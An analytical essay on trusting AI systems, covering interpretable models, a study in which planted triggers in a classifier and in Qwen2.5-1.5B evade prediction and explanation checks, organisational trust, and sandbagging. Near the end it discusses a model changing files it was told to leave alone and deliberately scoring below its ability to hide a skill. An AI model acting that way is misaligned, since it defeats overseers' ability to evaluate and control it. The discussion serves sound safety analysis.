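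People could read the rules of the model in that case, so it needed no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin recommends such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of a complex model cannot be fully accurate, because if it were, it could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, users don't know which ones. To predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, she offers a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use. This approach is much harder to apply to images and text, where single pixels or words mean little alone.

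Shakhovska and colleagues define a model's competence envelope as the range of conditions in which both its predictions and the explanations of them are reliable. They argue that no check based on predictions alone can replace a check of how a model makes them. To prove this, they construct two models that are identical except that one also responds to an input *v*, which is zero in all the test data. Suppose one model's logit is *x* and the other's is *x* + 8*v*. While *v* is zero, the models give the same predictions, so their accuracy, calibration and every other score are the same. If *v* becomes 1 when *x* is −2, the first model gives a probability of 0.12 and the second gives one above 0.99. In a simulation of this kind, the two models were equally accurate on the test data, but their accuracy was 82% and 41% after *v* became active.

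The proof is correct but shows less than the paper's title suggests. It limits the prediction-based checks to data in which *v* is always zero, so it formally restates the point that a record covers only the conditions in it. A tester who set *v* to 1 would see the difference immediately without looking inside either model. In practice, the tester may not know what to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and any of them could be a planted trigger. Examining the model's internals might narrow the search.

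The experiments do not show that the proposed explanation check would do this reliably. In one, the researchers planted a rare cue in the training data of a simple classifier that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. As they planted it in more messages, the share of other messages that the cue could push into the "widely forwarded" class rose from 28% to 88%, while the usual checks showed no problem. The explanation check measures how far the model's reliance on different features has moved from a reference, and its score rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The model would still have passed, because the limit used elsewhere in the paper is 0.20. Training on only 300 messages, with no attack, raised the score to 0.33.

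Shakhovska and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When a fifth of the training messages in one class contained the trigger, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and neither the prediction check nor the explanation check revealed it. They acknowledge this and attribute it to running the explanation check only on messages without the trigger, the same limitation that the prediction checks had. In all these experiments, outside software examined the model, so the results are not evidence for or against having a system explain itself.

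Accurately predicting a system's performance is enough for many individual decisions. People need explanations when they have to judge whether the system's past record still applies, or when they want to repair it. For both, an engineer's analysis or a model that people can read may be more useful than the system's own explanation, especially since language models' explanations are often incomplete or false.

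### Competence as one part of trust

Competence is only one reason to trust someone. A highly skilled surgeon may still recommend an unnecessary operation because it pays well. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They name three qualities that make a party seem trustworthy: ability, which is skill in a particular area; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the person who trusts; and integrity, which is keeping to principles that person accepts.

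Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations, but the distinction can also apply to machines, even if they have no motives. Benevolence corresponds to whether a system's objective matches the user's interests, and integrity to whether the system follows its instructions and reports accurately.

A capable system can still fall short on integrity. Suppose a model completes nearly every task but sometimes changes files that the user told it to leave alone. The user cannot tell from an accurate forecast of task completion whether the model will stay within its authorised scope.

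A model's self-reports cannot establish its integrity by themselves, because their value depends on that integrity. This holds even if success is defined to include staying within scope, so that the model's forecast of success covers it. Testers would have to detect every violation to check the forecast, and a user who relied on the forecast would be trusting the model about whether it will stay within scope, which is what is in doubt.

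Better self-knowledge can even make it easier for a model to be dishonest. Researchers worry that a model might deliberately score below its ability on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Barkan and colleagues point out that to hit a chosen score, the model has to predict which questions it can answer. An overconfident model would answer fewer correctly than it intended, and testers would probably notice the low score. Barkan and colleagues add that an agent that can predict its own failures would be more dangerous if someone used it for a cyberattack, where a failed action can lead to detection.
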